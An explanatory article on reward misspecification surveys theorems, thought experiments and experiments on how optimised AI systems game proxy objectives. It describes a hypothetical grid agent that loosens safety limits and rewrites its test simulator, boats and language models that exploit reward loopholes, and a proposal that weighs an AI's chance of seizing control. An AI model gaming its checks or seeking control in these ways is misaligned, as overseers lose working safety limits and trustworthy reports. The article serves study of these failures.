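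In their model, the designer's true reward gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1, but the agent receives a proxy reward instead. The agent knows exactly how its environment will respond to each policy (a plan for how to act), and it picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The researchers measure how many bits of information the proxy contains about the true reward. If the designer sends the agent a message of fixed length, such as a file of human ratings, the message must contain at least that many bits.

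They define catastrophe by comparing two agents that don't know what the designer wants. The first also knows nothing about its environment, so it is useless but mostly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over. The second understands its environment perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal, and may rearrange the world into something nobody wants. Performance counts as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold *V*, chosen to lie between the performance levels of these two agents.

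Let *ε* be the average value that comes from pursuing an arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. Let *p* be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome has the highest chance. Marklund and colleagues prove that a proxy can avoid catastrophe only if the information it contains is at least

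(1/*p*) × [*V* log₂(*V*/*ε*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *ε*))] bits.

If *V* is 0.5 and *ε* is 0.01, the part in square brackets is about 2.3 bits. With *p* at one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. With *p* at one in a trillion, the minimum is about 290 gigabytes.

The factor 1/*p* arises because the designer doesn't know in advance what will be possible. If the outcomes fall into 1,000 groups and only one group will turn out to be within the agent's reach, the agent will pick the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. Since it could be any group, the outcome with the highest proxy reward in each one has to be reasonably safe, and the designer has to supply the information 1,000 times over.

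Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits and rewrites the simulator so that the code still passes, which puts the grid at risk of a major blackout. The designers could forbid both tricks if they thought of them, but they couldn't list every trick in advance.

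The researchers guess that describing one exact course of events for this agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of such courses, which would plainly be too much. But these numbers are guesses about *ε* and *p*, and the theorem is compatible with the short novel.

### Goldilocks' law

A weaker agent with the same objective can be useful, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law. They start with a random choice among the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. They then adjust the probabilities to favour policies with higher expected proxy reward, multiplying each policy's probability by *e*^(*λ* × expected proxy reward) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number *λ* stands for optimisation pressure.

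Suppose there are 1,000 policies. The proxy correctly values 500 of them at 0.6 and 499 at 0.4. The last policy exploits a loophole, so its proxy reward is 1 but its true value is −1.

| Optimisation pressure *λ* | Chance of the loophole | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 1% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.44 |
| 20 | 85% | −0.77 |

As with the language model that wrote several drafts, a little pressure helps and a lot of it finds the flaw.

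The theorem holds even when the proxy contains very little information. For any limit above zero bits, some proxy within that limit does better than random choice under some positive amount of pressure. The proof uses a proxy made from a faint copy of the true reward plus random noise. At first, the gain is proportional to how much the true values of the starting policies vary.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it shows only that a suitable proxy exists. The proxy a designer has may not work, and the gain could be tiny. The theorem also doesn't specify how much pressure to apply. In the table, someone would have to know about the loophole to see that they should stop near 5.

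### How realistic are the assumptions?

The catastrophe theorem assumes that every outcome's true reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, so no outcome looks better than any other in advance, and learning the value of one gives no information about the others. Human preferences don't fit this assumption. Someone who dislikes a blackout on Monday will also dislike one on Tuesday, and the designer shouldn't have to specify both.

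Marklund and colleagues respond with a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same value. The factor 1/*p* then depends on the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given group. They argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. In the extreme case they analyse, the agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none.

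This seems too pessimistic. Next year could pass without a blackout in countless ways, which differ in the weather, in what people order for lunch and in other details that the agent can't choose and the designer doesn't care about. The agent could almost never bring about one exact version of the year, but it might reach some version without a blackout most of the time. If so, *p* for these versions as a group is close to 1, and the theorem requires only a few bits. The theorem then doesn't show that the task is hopeless. It also doesn't show that a few bits would be enough, because "no blackout" may leave out other things that matter.

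The researchers also expect the prior, the probabilities before anyone has learned anything, to be "symmetric", so that all uninformed policies are equally good. Goldilocks' law needs something close to this. If one uninformed policy, such as doing nothing, is clearly the best, it is the only policy in the starting set, so there are no alternatives to optimise over and the theorem doesn't apply. Real designers usually know that leaving a grid alone is safer than sending it random commands, so their prior is unlikely to be symmetric.

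It also matters whose uncertainty the prior describes. The catastrophe paper treats the true reward as unknown to the agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that the prior should describe the designer's uncertainty instead. In their view, designers could in principle write down what they want given enough time, but don't yet know what that description would be. Such a designer still knows a great deal, for example that people need air, and the bound counts only information beyond the prior.

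In the same paper, they call one of their earlier measures of catastrophe "problematic". An early version of the catastrophe paper measured disaster partly by what a highly capable agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, which depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. Their new definition compares the value the agent achieves with the value if nobody deployed it, and with the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as filling the world of the game Minecraft with random blocks. Performance is more catastrophic the further it falls from the first of these two values towards the second. In one small example, the two values are 7.8 and 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 has undone half the benefit. The new definition makes it easier to say how bad an outcome is, but the paper doesn't use it to prove a new catastrophe theorem.

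The most important assumption in practice may be that the designer fixes the objective before the agent learns what is possible. If the agent could find out which of the 1,000 groups of outcomes is within reach and then ask the designer about that group, the designer would need to supply about a thousandth as much information. Marklund and colleagues agree that updating the objective should make the task easier, but leave open when it would prevent catastrophe.

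Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a related result for their own model. If the proxy contains the features with the highest current sensitivity, and the agent doesn't waste resources, then small improvements in the proxy also improve true utility. In Neth's example, suppose the agent starts with *x* at 1 and *y* at 4.17, which uses all the resources and gives a total of 5.17. Maximising *x* then raises the total until both features reach 3.32. A designer who changes the objective at that point gets the best possible state, while one who never changes it ends up with 4.25. To know when to change it, though, the designer has to measure *y*, and designers often leave a feature out of the metric because they can't measure it.

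Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective produced by modern industrial AI development, but this is true only if their other assumptions also hold. Today's systems don't know exactly how the world will respond to every policy. Developers also often stop training early and deploy a system with its parameters frozen, so it isn't explicitly maximising its training objective when people use it. The researchers say some people worry that such systems may still behave as if they were maximising an objective, and call for work on when frozen systems are safe.

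## Thought experiments: objectives that count smiles, priced goods or happy minds

When designers forbid one easy imitation of what they want, an agent that maximises the metric moves on to the next easiest. Anyone can test a proposed objective for this on paper, before building the agent, by finding the easiest way to satisfy it, adding the obvious fix and searching again. People have done this for objectives that count smiles, priced goods or happy minds. Happy minds are the hardest case, because it isn't clear that the ones that are easiest to produce are imitations.

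### Smiles

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, proposed a way to make powerful AI care about people. Developers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire what those machines learned into more intelligent ones as their basic values. Whatever the simple machines learned to detect would be a proxy for the true goal, which is happy people.

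Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, objected in 2003 that a euphoric drug would satisfy this objective, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". In a 2006 draft he asked whether the AI would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Each picture would need only a speck of matter, rather than the food, friends and years of care that a happy person needs.

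Hibbard (2003) replied by email that an intelligent machine predicts the long-term effects of its actions. It would come to associate happiness with family life, freedom and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. A baby first loves its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and later attaches these simple values to a much richer picture of her. Hibbard added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice and had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

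Hibbard (2006) later answered more bluntly that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, its recognition of human expressions will be better than ours and "will certainly not be fooled" by tiny smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he called it a contradiction to imagine an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but unable to tell a smiley from a human face.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky answers that telling two things apart is different from deciding which category they belong in. Suppose the training examples of smiles are three human smiles, and the counterexamples are frowns, cats, a boat and a car. A rule that counts only human smiles fits these examples, but so does a rule that also counts molecular smiley faces, because none appeared in training. A superintelligence would see that a molecular smiley is unusual, but the examples don't determine whether it counts as a smile.

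An enormous number of rules fit the labelled examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on each side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. Each rule either includes or excludes each image, which gives 2^(2^65,536) possible rules. Each labelled example only halves the number that remain. The learner therefore has to favour some rules over others from the start, and the rules it favours may not be the ones its designers intended.

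Suppose the recogniser counts as smiles exactly what Hibbard would. Yudkowsky argues that a powerful enough AI would then wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. This repair rules out false smiles but not smiles without happiness. Greater intelligence wouldn't help, because an AI that understood the difference would still be rewarded for smiles, and would know that making people happy was an inefficient way to produce them.

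Hibbard had already proposed another repair in 2004, in which the AI would keep learning what happiness is, guided by agreement from those it currently recognises as human. Yudkowsky replied that such an AI would mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make. The repair is also circular, because if the AI ever comes to recognise a talking machine as a person, the machine's agreement can help confirm the AI's next mistake.

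Hibbard was right that an AI could tell a smiley from a happy person. Today's models do this easily, and can explain why nobody would want a galaxy full of smileys. But this knowledge protects people only if the AI's objective depends on it. A thought experiment can't settle the remaining disagreement, which is whether an agent trained on signs of happiness comes to value happiness, as Hibbard thinks babies come to value their mothers, or goes on valuing the signs.

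Early tests might not reveal the problem either, because a weak AI can get smiles only by pleasing people and so would seem to work well. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay added that if the AI values every smile equally, the few it gets this way hardly matter to it, so its main reason to behave well would be to convince the programmers to trust it with the means to make trillions of smiles.

### Paperclips that cost one cent

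Another commenter on the same essay suggested that an objective measured in dollars would be fairly unambiguous. A later online exchange explored a similar idea, starting from the story of an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns all available matter into them. The proposer changed the instruction to making paperclips that cost one cent in the human economy. The AI could then no longer succeed by killing everyone, because that would destroy the economy.

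The price condition also seems to limit production. Suppose people buy 100 billion paperclips a year at one cent each. If the AI makes many more, the price falls below a cent and the extra paperclips don't count.

A critic asked how the AI would determine the price of a paperclip. If it uses the latest sale, as market capitalisation does, it could destroy the economy to end trading. The price would then stay at one cent however many paperclips the AI made, whereas oversupply would normally lower it. The critic imagined the last two survivors fighting back by building a home shaped like a giant paperclip, which one sells to the other for exactly one cent in front of the AI's sensor. They then trade an ordinary paperclip for a tiny fraction of a cent, so the AI has to use new market prices.

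The proposer tried to repair the objective by requiring an active market. The critic replied that "active" is hard to define, since software already does much of the trading in shares. If trades between programs count, the AI can engage in wash trading by creating programs that trade paperclips with each other, under rules that block any trade that would move the price.

Designers could also require human buyers. The AI could then pay people two cents for each paperclip they buy for one cent. The buyers are real and choose freely, but they still don't want the paperclips. Requiring human buyers makes it more expensive to fake demand but doesn't prevent it. The AI loses a cent per sale, so it can't do this forever unless it has another source of money.

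The proposer suggested teaching an AI a more general rule than that monopoly is bad or wash trading is bad, namely that it should never completely control the system that rewards it. An AI that understood reward systems could work out that nobody would ask for such control. The proposer distinguished taking control in this way from finding unexpected solutions, some of which are very good. The critic was unconvinced, and argued that markets, evolution and several methods of machine learning are so similar mathematically that rewarding an AI through a market may not be a different idea from giving it an ordinary objective.

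The proposer's idea has some merit. A price is evidence of what people want only if they could have refused to pay it. Once the AI sets the price itself, that evidence is lost, and a capable AI could notice this without a list of forbidden tricks. But an AI that only pursues a high score has no reason to care whether the score is informative. The rule also forbids only complete control, so an AI that made 99% of the trades would comply with it, as would one that paid its customers. Forbidding all influence would go too far, because making better paperclips also affects what people will pay.

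### Minds that are easy to please

Designers could tell the AI to increase welfare itself rather than signs of it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes several ways in which minds running on computers might get far more welfare than people do from the same resources.

The easiest way to produce welfare depends on what welfare is. On one theory, a life goes well if it satisfies the preferences of whoever is living it. An engineer could then create a mind whose only wish is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone presses a particular red button at least once. The first wish is already satisfied, and one press of the button would satisfy the second. Such a mind may not need to be conscious, if having a preference only means behaving in ways that a preference would explain.

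Some philosophers exclude unreasonable preferences, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass. Others count a preference only if its owner endorses it, or is disposed to feel joy or stress about it. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could probably meet these conditions too, by creating minds that want love, knowledge and achievement and giving them close equivalents in virtual reality. This would take more resources than pressing a button, but perhaps far fewer than supporting a human life.

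Mass production could further reduce the resources needed for each mind. Software is easy to copy, so a new adult mind could replace a deleted one at once, whereas people need nine months to produce a baby. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, giving 120 months of life instead of one.

The best size for a mind depends on whether its welfare grows slower or faster than its cost. If welfare is the square root of cost, a budget of 1,000,000 could buy one mind with a welfare of 1,000, or a million tiny minds with a welfare of 1 each, for a total of 1,000,000. If welfare is the square of cost, the single large mind has a welfare of a trillion, while the tiny ones still total a million. It would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were best.

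*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that having many digital minds isn't necessarily an efficient way to produce welfare. A million of them may have more total welfare than one person, but if they also use a million times the resources, they may produce no more welfare per unit of resources. The paper also notes that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence, beyond the falling cost of computer hardware, that digital minds would be cheap to run.

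### Imitations, or real value at low cost?

The factory's pins cheated the owner because nobody could build anything with them. A vaccine that saves lives for a cent a dose is also cheap, but a health ministry that counts lives saved should welcome it. Low cost is therefore a fault only if the unit lacks the value that the metric is supposed to count. To tell whether the mind that likes red buttons is more like the pins or the vaccine, we need a view about what is good.

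A total utilitarian holds that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare. If welfare means satisfied preferences of any kind, the button-lover adds a lot of welfare for the few resources it uses. If welfare means pleasure and the button-lover feels nothing, it adds no welfare, but a mind that feels intense pleasure and uses few resources still adds a lot. According to Shulman and Bostrom, the simplest utilitarian view implies that once such minds exist, we should give them all our resources and let humanity die out if it is no longer useful to them.

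Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise instead, in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian would consider this about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom think it might also be at least 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because an economy run by digital minds would be much richer. According to the critique, the 90% figure is unclear, but it may rest on the idea that extra resources matter little to people who are already very rich. If the figure is roughly right, humanity would lose little by sharing, even if the digital minds had no real welfare.

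*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future* treats pleasure itself as a proxy. At present, only living things feel pleasure, so the way to get more of it is to improve lives. With better technology, someone could produce pleasure without improving lives, for example by simulating a man at the moment his girlfriend agrees to marry him and running that moment on a loop, without simulating the rest of the relationship. The most efficient source of pleasure might be a simulated butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold, repeated as many times as the available computers allow.

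Even if the minds that took the least computing power to simulate had lives, they might live alone. A simulated person who knows other people has to keep track of them, which takes more computing power. A group of 1,000 people who all know each other has 499,500 relationships. It might take less computing power to simulate 1,000 people who each live alone on an island with some trees and rocks, and adjust their minds so that they don't feel lonely.

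A utilitarian might reply that pleasure requires consciousness, which might require something like a life. The essay compares this reply to a defence of GDP, the total output of an economy. Someone who insists that GDP will always track welfare, but agrees that we shouldn't maximise it if it stopped doing so, already values welfare and not GDP. Similarly, anyone who would reject the butterflies if they turned out to be possible doesn't think that pleasure is all that matters.

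This argument is persuasive against people who would reject the butterflies, but some utilitarians would accept them. They think pleasure is the only good thing, so a universe of butterflies would be excellent if it contained the most pleasure. The essay calls this view conceivable but "pretty absurd". A less drastic response is to count pleasure only when it is part of a life. The essay accepts this, but a utilitarian who adopts it has to explain what a life adds, and might have to ignore the pleasure of some animals.

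### Repeated experiences and copied minds

The loop and the butterflies have no variety. Shulman and Bostrom mention that digital minds needn't get bored with pleasures as people do, which would make them easier to keep happy. According to the critique, a mind that never tires of one pleasure might never do anything else. This could be a very good life if only pleasure matters, but if a good life needs a balance of friendship, knowledge and other things, it would be worse than an ordinary person's. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value.

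Mass production also raises the question of whether a second identical mind adds anything. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. If copying a brain in severe pain added no experience, there would seem to be no moral objection to making the copy, a conclusion few people would accept.

Two identical experiences could still be worth less than twice as much as one. A participant in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* asks whether people who are unimpressed by copies doubt that the second experience exists or just think it is worth less. If two identical agonies are twice as bad as one, people who hold the second view have to explain why two identical pleasures aren't twice as good.

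If an AI's designers counted only distinct experiences, they would rule out exact copies but not trivial variations. The AI's easiest response would be to keep the butterfly and change a detail. With 40 details that can each take two forms, such as whether a certain petal is torn, there are more than a trillion different afternoons on the marigold. Someone who wanted variety would hardly be satisfied with them. Random noise would also count as distinct, because it almost never repeats itself, so a useful rule would have to specify which differences matter.

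Another response is that morality is about making people happy, not about creating happy people. New minds would then add nothing to the score, however few resources they took to create. Shulman and Bostrom object that, on a strict version of this view, we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of people who don't exist yet. According to the critique, someone can deny that creating happy people is good and still care about preventing harm to future people. But an AI that counted only existing people's satisfied preferences might still inflate its score by changing those people until all they wanted was for someone to press a red button.

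### The repugnant conclusion

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared a large population of very happy people with a far larger one whose lives are barely worth living. The total view ranks populations by their total welfare, so it ranks the second population higher if it is large enough. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

For example, 10 billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 1 trillion, while 10 trillion people with a welfare of 0.2 each have a total of 2 trillion. Each life counts at its own value, however low, so these totals are not inflated the way MollyCoin's market cap was. Anyone who objects to ranking the second population higher has to argue that total welfare isn't what matters.

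The obvious repairs have problems too. Ranking populations by average welfare favours the happy population, with an average of 100, over the one with an average of 0.2. But it also makes it bad to add people with a welfare of 90 to a world where the average is 100, even if nobody else is affected. An AI could maximise the average with a population of one ecstatic mind.

A second repair is to subtract a threshold from each person's welfare before adding up the total. With a threshold of 1, the 10 trillion lives each count as −0.8 and the total is −8 trillion. But adding 1,000 people with a welfare of 0.5 each then changes the total by −500, while adding one person in agony, with a welfare of −100, changes it by only −101. The metric therefore ranks adding the person in agony above adding 1,000 people whose lives are worth living.

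Shulman and Bostrom mention that Parfit found it hard to imagine one life millions of times more worth living than the best human lives, but easy to imagine millions of times more people. Digital minds would make the comparison practical, because someone might be able to choose between a few very good lives and an enormous number of lives that each need few resources. An AI that followed the total view would choose whichever option gave the larger sum of wellbeing, so its designers would have to take a position on a question philosophers still dispute.

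### Is value fragile?

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He argues that leaving out any one of several values would be enough to ruin the future, though he doesn't claim that every mistake would. An AI that shared all our values except our dislike of repetition might replay one perfect experience forever. If it valued the feeling of discovery but not real discoveries, it would produce the feeling without the discoveries. And if its values left out consciousness, it might make real discoveries with no conscious being to enjoy them.

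These examples resemble the proofs about unmentioned features, but the claim is broader because it also covers values that are present but slightly wrong. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs an argument for it in *An even deeper atheism*, based on the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. If the wrong values stop agreeing with the right ones at all outside familiar cases, the option that scores highest on the wrong values is no better, judged by the right values, than one picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth very little.

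Carlsmith says this argument isn't conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He also cites the AI researcher Katja Grace's observation that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific kinds of small difference. Removing consciousness altogether is a small change to a written list of values but a large one to what the list describes.

Carlsmith mainly worries that the argument seems to apply to other people as well as AIs. Some of his friends would be content with endless repeated bliss, or with a pleasant life in a simulation. If these preferences survived reflection, Yudkowsky would have to regard a future run by those friends as nearly worthless. Two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure would have to say the same of each other. Since anyone's values can change after reading a book or falling in love, a person might end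 up trusting only their present self with the future.

Carlsmith thinks nobody has properly defended the convenient assumption that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. But he also thinks that many people, if they controlled the future, would make it far better than one full of paperclips. If so, some differences in values do little harm even under strong optimisation, and this may also be true of differences between some AIs' values and ours. The harm probably depends on the kind of difference. For example, an AI that wants to be honest but has a slightly odd idea of honesty seems less dangerous than one that has never valued honesty.

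It also matters whether the AI's objective has a limit. An AI with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible competes with people for every scrap of metal, while one with the goal of making at least one paperclip can achieve it and leave the rest of the world available for other purposes.

### When a cheap preference is an advantage

A proposal from 2026 builds on this difference. Training may leave an AI with preferences that its developers didn't intend, and some of these may take almost no resources to satisfy. Under the proposal, developers would identify these preferences and satisfy them, as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. The idea is that a satisfied preference is less likely to lead to harm, just as a person who gets regular meals is less likely to steal food.

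Suppose an AI wants a reward of 1 on each task and doesn't mind whether the reward affects the version people use. Developers could calculate the update this reward would produce and leave it out of the version they release. Doing this for every answer would raise the cost of running the AI by about 70%, but they might need to do it only for important work. They would also give a small bonus for good results, so that the AI kept trying.

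To find out what the AI wants, developers would offer it a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble on something better, and raise the payment until it chose the guarantee. Suppose it prefers a guaranteed reward of 1 to any gamble with more than a 1% chance of getting nothing. It should then cooperate unless its chance of seizing control is more than about 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep their promise. If it is 90% confident, it should cooperate unless its chance of seizing control is above about 89%.

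Pressing the red button and obtaining the guaranteed reward are equally easy, but an AI told to maximise welfare would count every press as an achievement. Under the proposal, developers don't count the guaranteed reward as evidence of good work, so the AI can't mislead them by obtaining it. Similarly, a factory owner who paid the manager a fixed salary would remove the manager's reason to make pins, but might also weaken the reason to make nails.

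The AI might also become lazier if it got most of its reward whatever it did. A little extra training could fix this, according to the proposal, but it might also make the AI harder to satisfy. But an AI that no longer worried about its score might do better on work that people find hard to check, because it would have less reason to make poor work look good.

A more serious problem is that after one preference is satisfied, the AI's other preferences still shape its behavior. If an AI cares mostly about reward and a little about being helpful, giving it the reward could make it behave like a helpful AI. If its other motive is to gain power, giving it the reward could make it behave like an AI that wants only power. Developers would need to know which other motive their AI had, and it might not tell them. The author tried a simple version on Claude Opus 4.6, which generally denied having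 preferences of its own. In one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a $50 donation to charity, and in the other it declined to choose.

The proposal is meant for AIs that can't yet be confident of taking control. A vastly more powerful AI might put its chance of success above 99%, in which case even a promise it fully believed might not be enough.

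## Experiments: AI systems trained on scores they could inflate

Researchers have trained many AI systems on scores that were easy to inflate. You can't tell from the score alone whether such a system got better, so each experiment needs a separate check of the true goal, not used in training. For a simulated boat, someone can watch whether it finishes the race. Written answers are much harder to check, and most researchers use another AI model to do it.

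### Rewards that never ran out

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards by trial and error. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used this method to train a system to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained system would almost never reach a distant goal by chance, so they also rewarded it for getting closer. Because they didn't punish it for moving away, it learned to ride in circles.

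Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the bicycle earns one point for each metre it moves closer. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle 20 metres across brings the bicycle 20 metres closer and then takes it 20 metres back, so each lap earns 20 points. After 50 laps the bicycle has earned as much as if it had reached the goal, and it can keep circling to earn more. If it lost a point for each metre it moved away, a lap would earn nothing.

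In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score. The developers had assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) cites the boat as a case where a bonus for progress changed which behaviour scored highest. A theorem on such bonuses shows how to prevent this.

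Both rewards counted every repetition in full, as MollyCoin's market cap counted every token. Both failures were easy to notice, because anyone watching could see that the bicycle and the boat weren't making progress.

### A gold model in place of people

To find out whether training has improved a language model's answers, researchers would ideally ask people to compare thousands of them, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used an AI model in place of the people. Their experiment had four steps:

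1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and left it unchanged throughout. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth.
2. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the one it scored higher in each pair.
3. They trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict these choices. These were the proxies.
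4. They optimised a language model against one proxy at a time, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and had the gold model score the results.

As optimisation went on, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for each method. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original, and let *R* be the gain in gold score. Then

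*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*) for best-of-N, and

*R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The number *α* mostly determines how fast the answers improve at first, and *β* how quickly the proxy's flaws cancel the improvement. The best-of-N curve peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) and returns to zero at twice that distance, while the reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak.

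For best-of-N, *d*² is log *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, so we can calculate the gain for any number of drafts. The table uses invented values, with *α* equal to 1 and two values of *β*.

| Drafts | Distance *d* | Gain if *β* = 0.2 | Gain if *β* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 | 2.50 |

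With the larger *β*, the gain peaks at about 1,400 drafts. At 60,000 drafts it is only slightly lower, and it would not fall to zero until about 200 billion. Halving *β* doubles the height of the peak and moves it twice as far away.

In the experiment, larger proxy reward models had smaller values of *β*, so the gold score peaked higher and after more optimisation, but the formula still predicts an eventual decline. Training the proxy on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than guessing.

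Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, then tested it with up to 60,000. It still fitted, which is better evidence than a fit to data they had already seen. They also tried the usual KL penalty for moving away from the original model. It worked like stopping the training early, and didn't improve the gold score the model could reach at a given distance from the original. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

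They also tried two sizes of language model. The larger model's gold score peaked at almost the same distance as the smaller one's, though one might expect a larger model to exploit the proxy sooner. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from optimisation.

Random error with a bell-curve distribution can't explain the decline, because the gold score would then have kept rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any the proxy was trained on.

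The gold model may not be a fair stand-in for people. It could understate the damage, because the proxies learned from its choices and share its basic design, so it may overrate the same answers they do. The gold score could then rise where people would see no improvement. But the gold model could also exaggerate the damage. Its scores may be unreliable on the strange answers that appear late in training, and people might not mind some of the answers it marks down. The experiment is good evidence that a trained judge stops agreeing with the source of its training data when someone optimises against it, but weaker evidence about when people would notice.

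### More accurate judges, worse training

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) applied a similar design to creative writing, with newer models, in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. They trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters on about 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit to predict which story got more votes. On pairs it hadn't seen, it picked the one with more votes 79% of the time.

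The proxies were smaller language models that read two stories and judged which was better. Some gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. Another language model wrote two stories for each prompt, the proxy chose one, and training made the writing model more likely to produce stories like the chosen one. The researchers tracked quality with Elo ratings calculated from the gold model's comparisons.

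In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's rating climbed to 803 and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the gold model would prefer the writer's best version to its final one about 85% of the time. By the end of that run, a writer trained with an off-the-shelf judge had a rating of 542, so training the judge had led to a lower-rated writer.

At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only judges did on a fixed set of stories by people. Yet writers trained by verdict-only judges reached a higher peak in seven of eight comparisons. Similarly, one judge was right on 79.2% of the fixed pairs at an earlier stage of its training and on 82.3% at a later stage, but the earlier version trained the better writer.

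Developers often choose a judge by its accuracy on existing examples, and these results suggest that doing so can lead them to the wrong one. The results don't show that reasoning itself caused the problem, because Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods.

Larger judges helped here too. Each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a rating roughly 116 to 136 points higher, even when the judge was already bigger than the writer.

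Writing could get a high gold rating and still be very repetitive. In one run, 94% of the stories at the peak began with the same line. An opening that the judge rates highly takes little effort to repeat, because the writer can use it for any prompt. A reader might like the line in one story but would probably be annoyed after ten.

The researchers also had a different model from the same family compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of training. It preferred the story from the writer trained with the verdict-only judge in 42 pairs, close to the 40 expected by chance. The gold model was also a verdict-only judge, so some of the advantage it found may reflect preferences it shared with the proxies.

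### Longer answers and fuller checklists

A language model can easily make an answer longer without making it more informative, by repeating a point, adding a heading or appending a disclaimer. People who rate answers often prefer the longer one, perhaps because it looks more thorough, and reward models learn this preference from their ratings.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments by Singhal and colleagues in which answers got steadily longer during training, with repeated statements and empty phrases. Length accounted for a large part of the apparent improvement. The survey also covers work by Zheng and colleagues, who found that reward models that grade reasoning one step at a time gave longer steps higher scores even when the logic was the same.

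Some length is useful, since a one-line answer to a hard question usually leaves something out. As with the token counts at Meta, the problem arises at high values. If longer answers were always better in the training examples, a reward model may keep adding points for length well beyond what readers want. Gao and colleagues saw this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers to questions that needed short ones.

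Some developers replace the single score with a checklist, called a rubric, for each question. A judge model ticks off the items an answer satisfies, and the reward is the weighted share of items ticked. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this method on questions about medicine and science. They trained one language model with a weak judge and another with a strong one, then had a panel of three leading models from different companies check the ticks.

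With the weak judge, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score soon levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the items for which the model had just started to get credit. In medicine, the share of these new credits that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. In science, it rose from 63% to 75%. Often an item asked for two things and the weak judge accepted an answer with only one.

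The strong judge made far fewer such mistakes. The panel rejected between 15% and 28% of the new ticks, with no upward trend.

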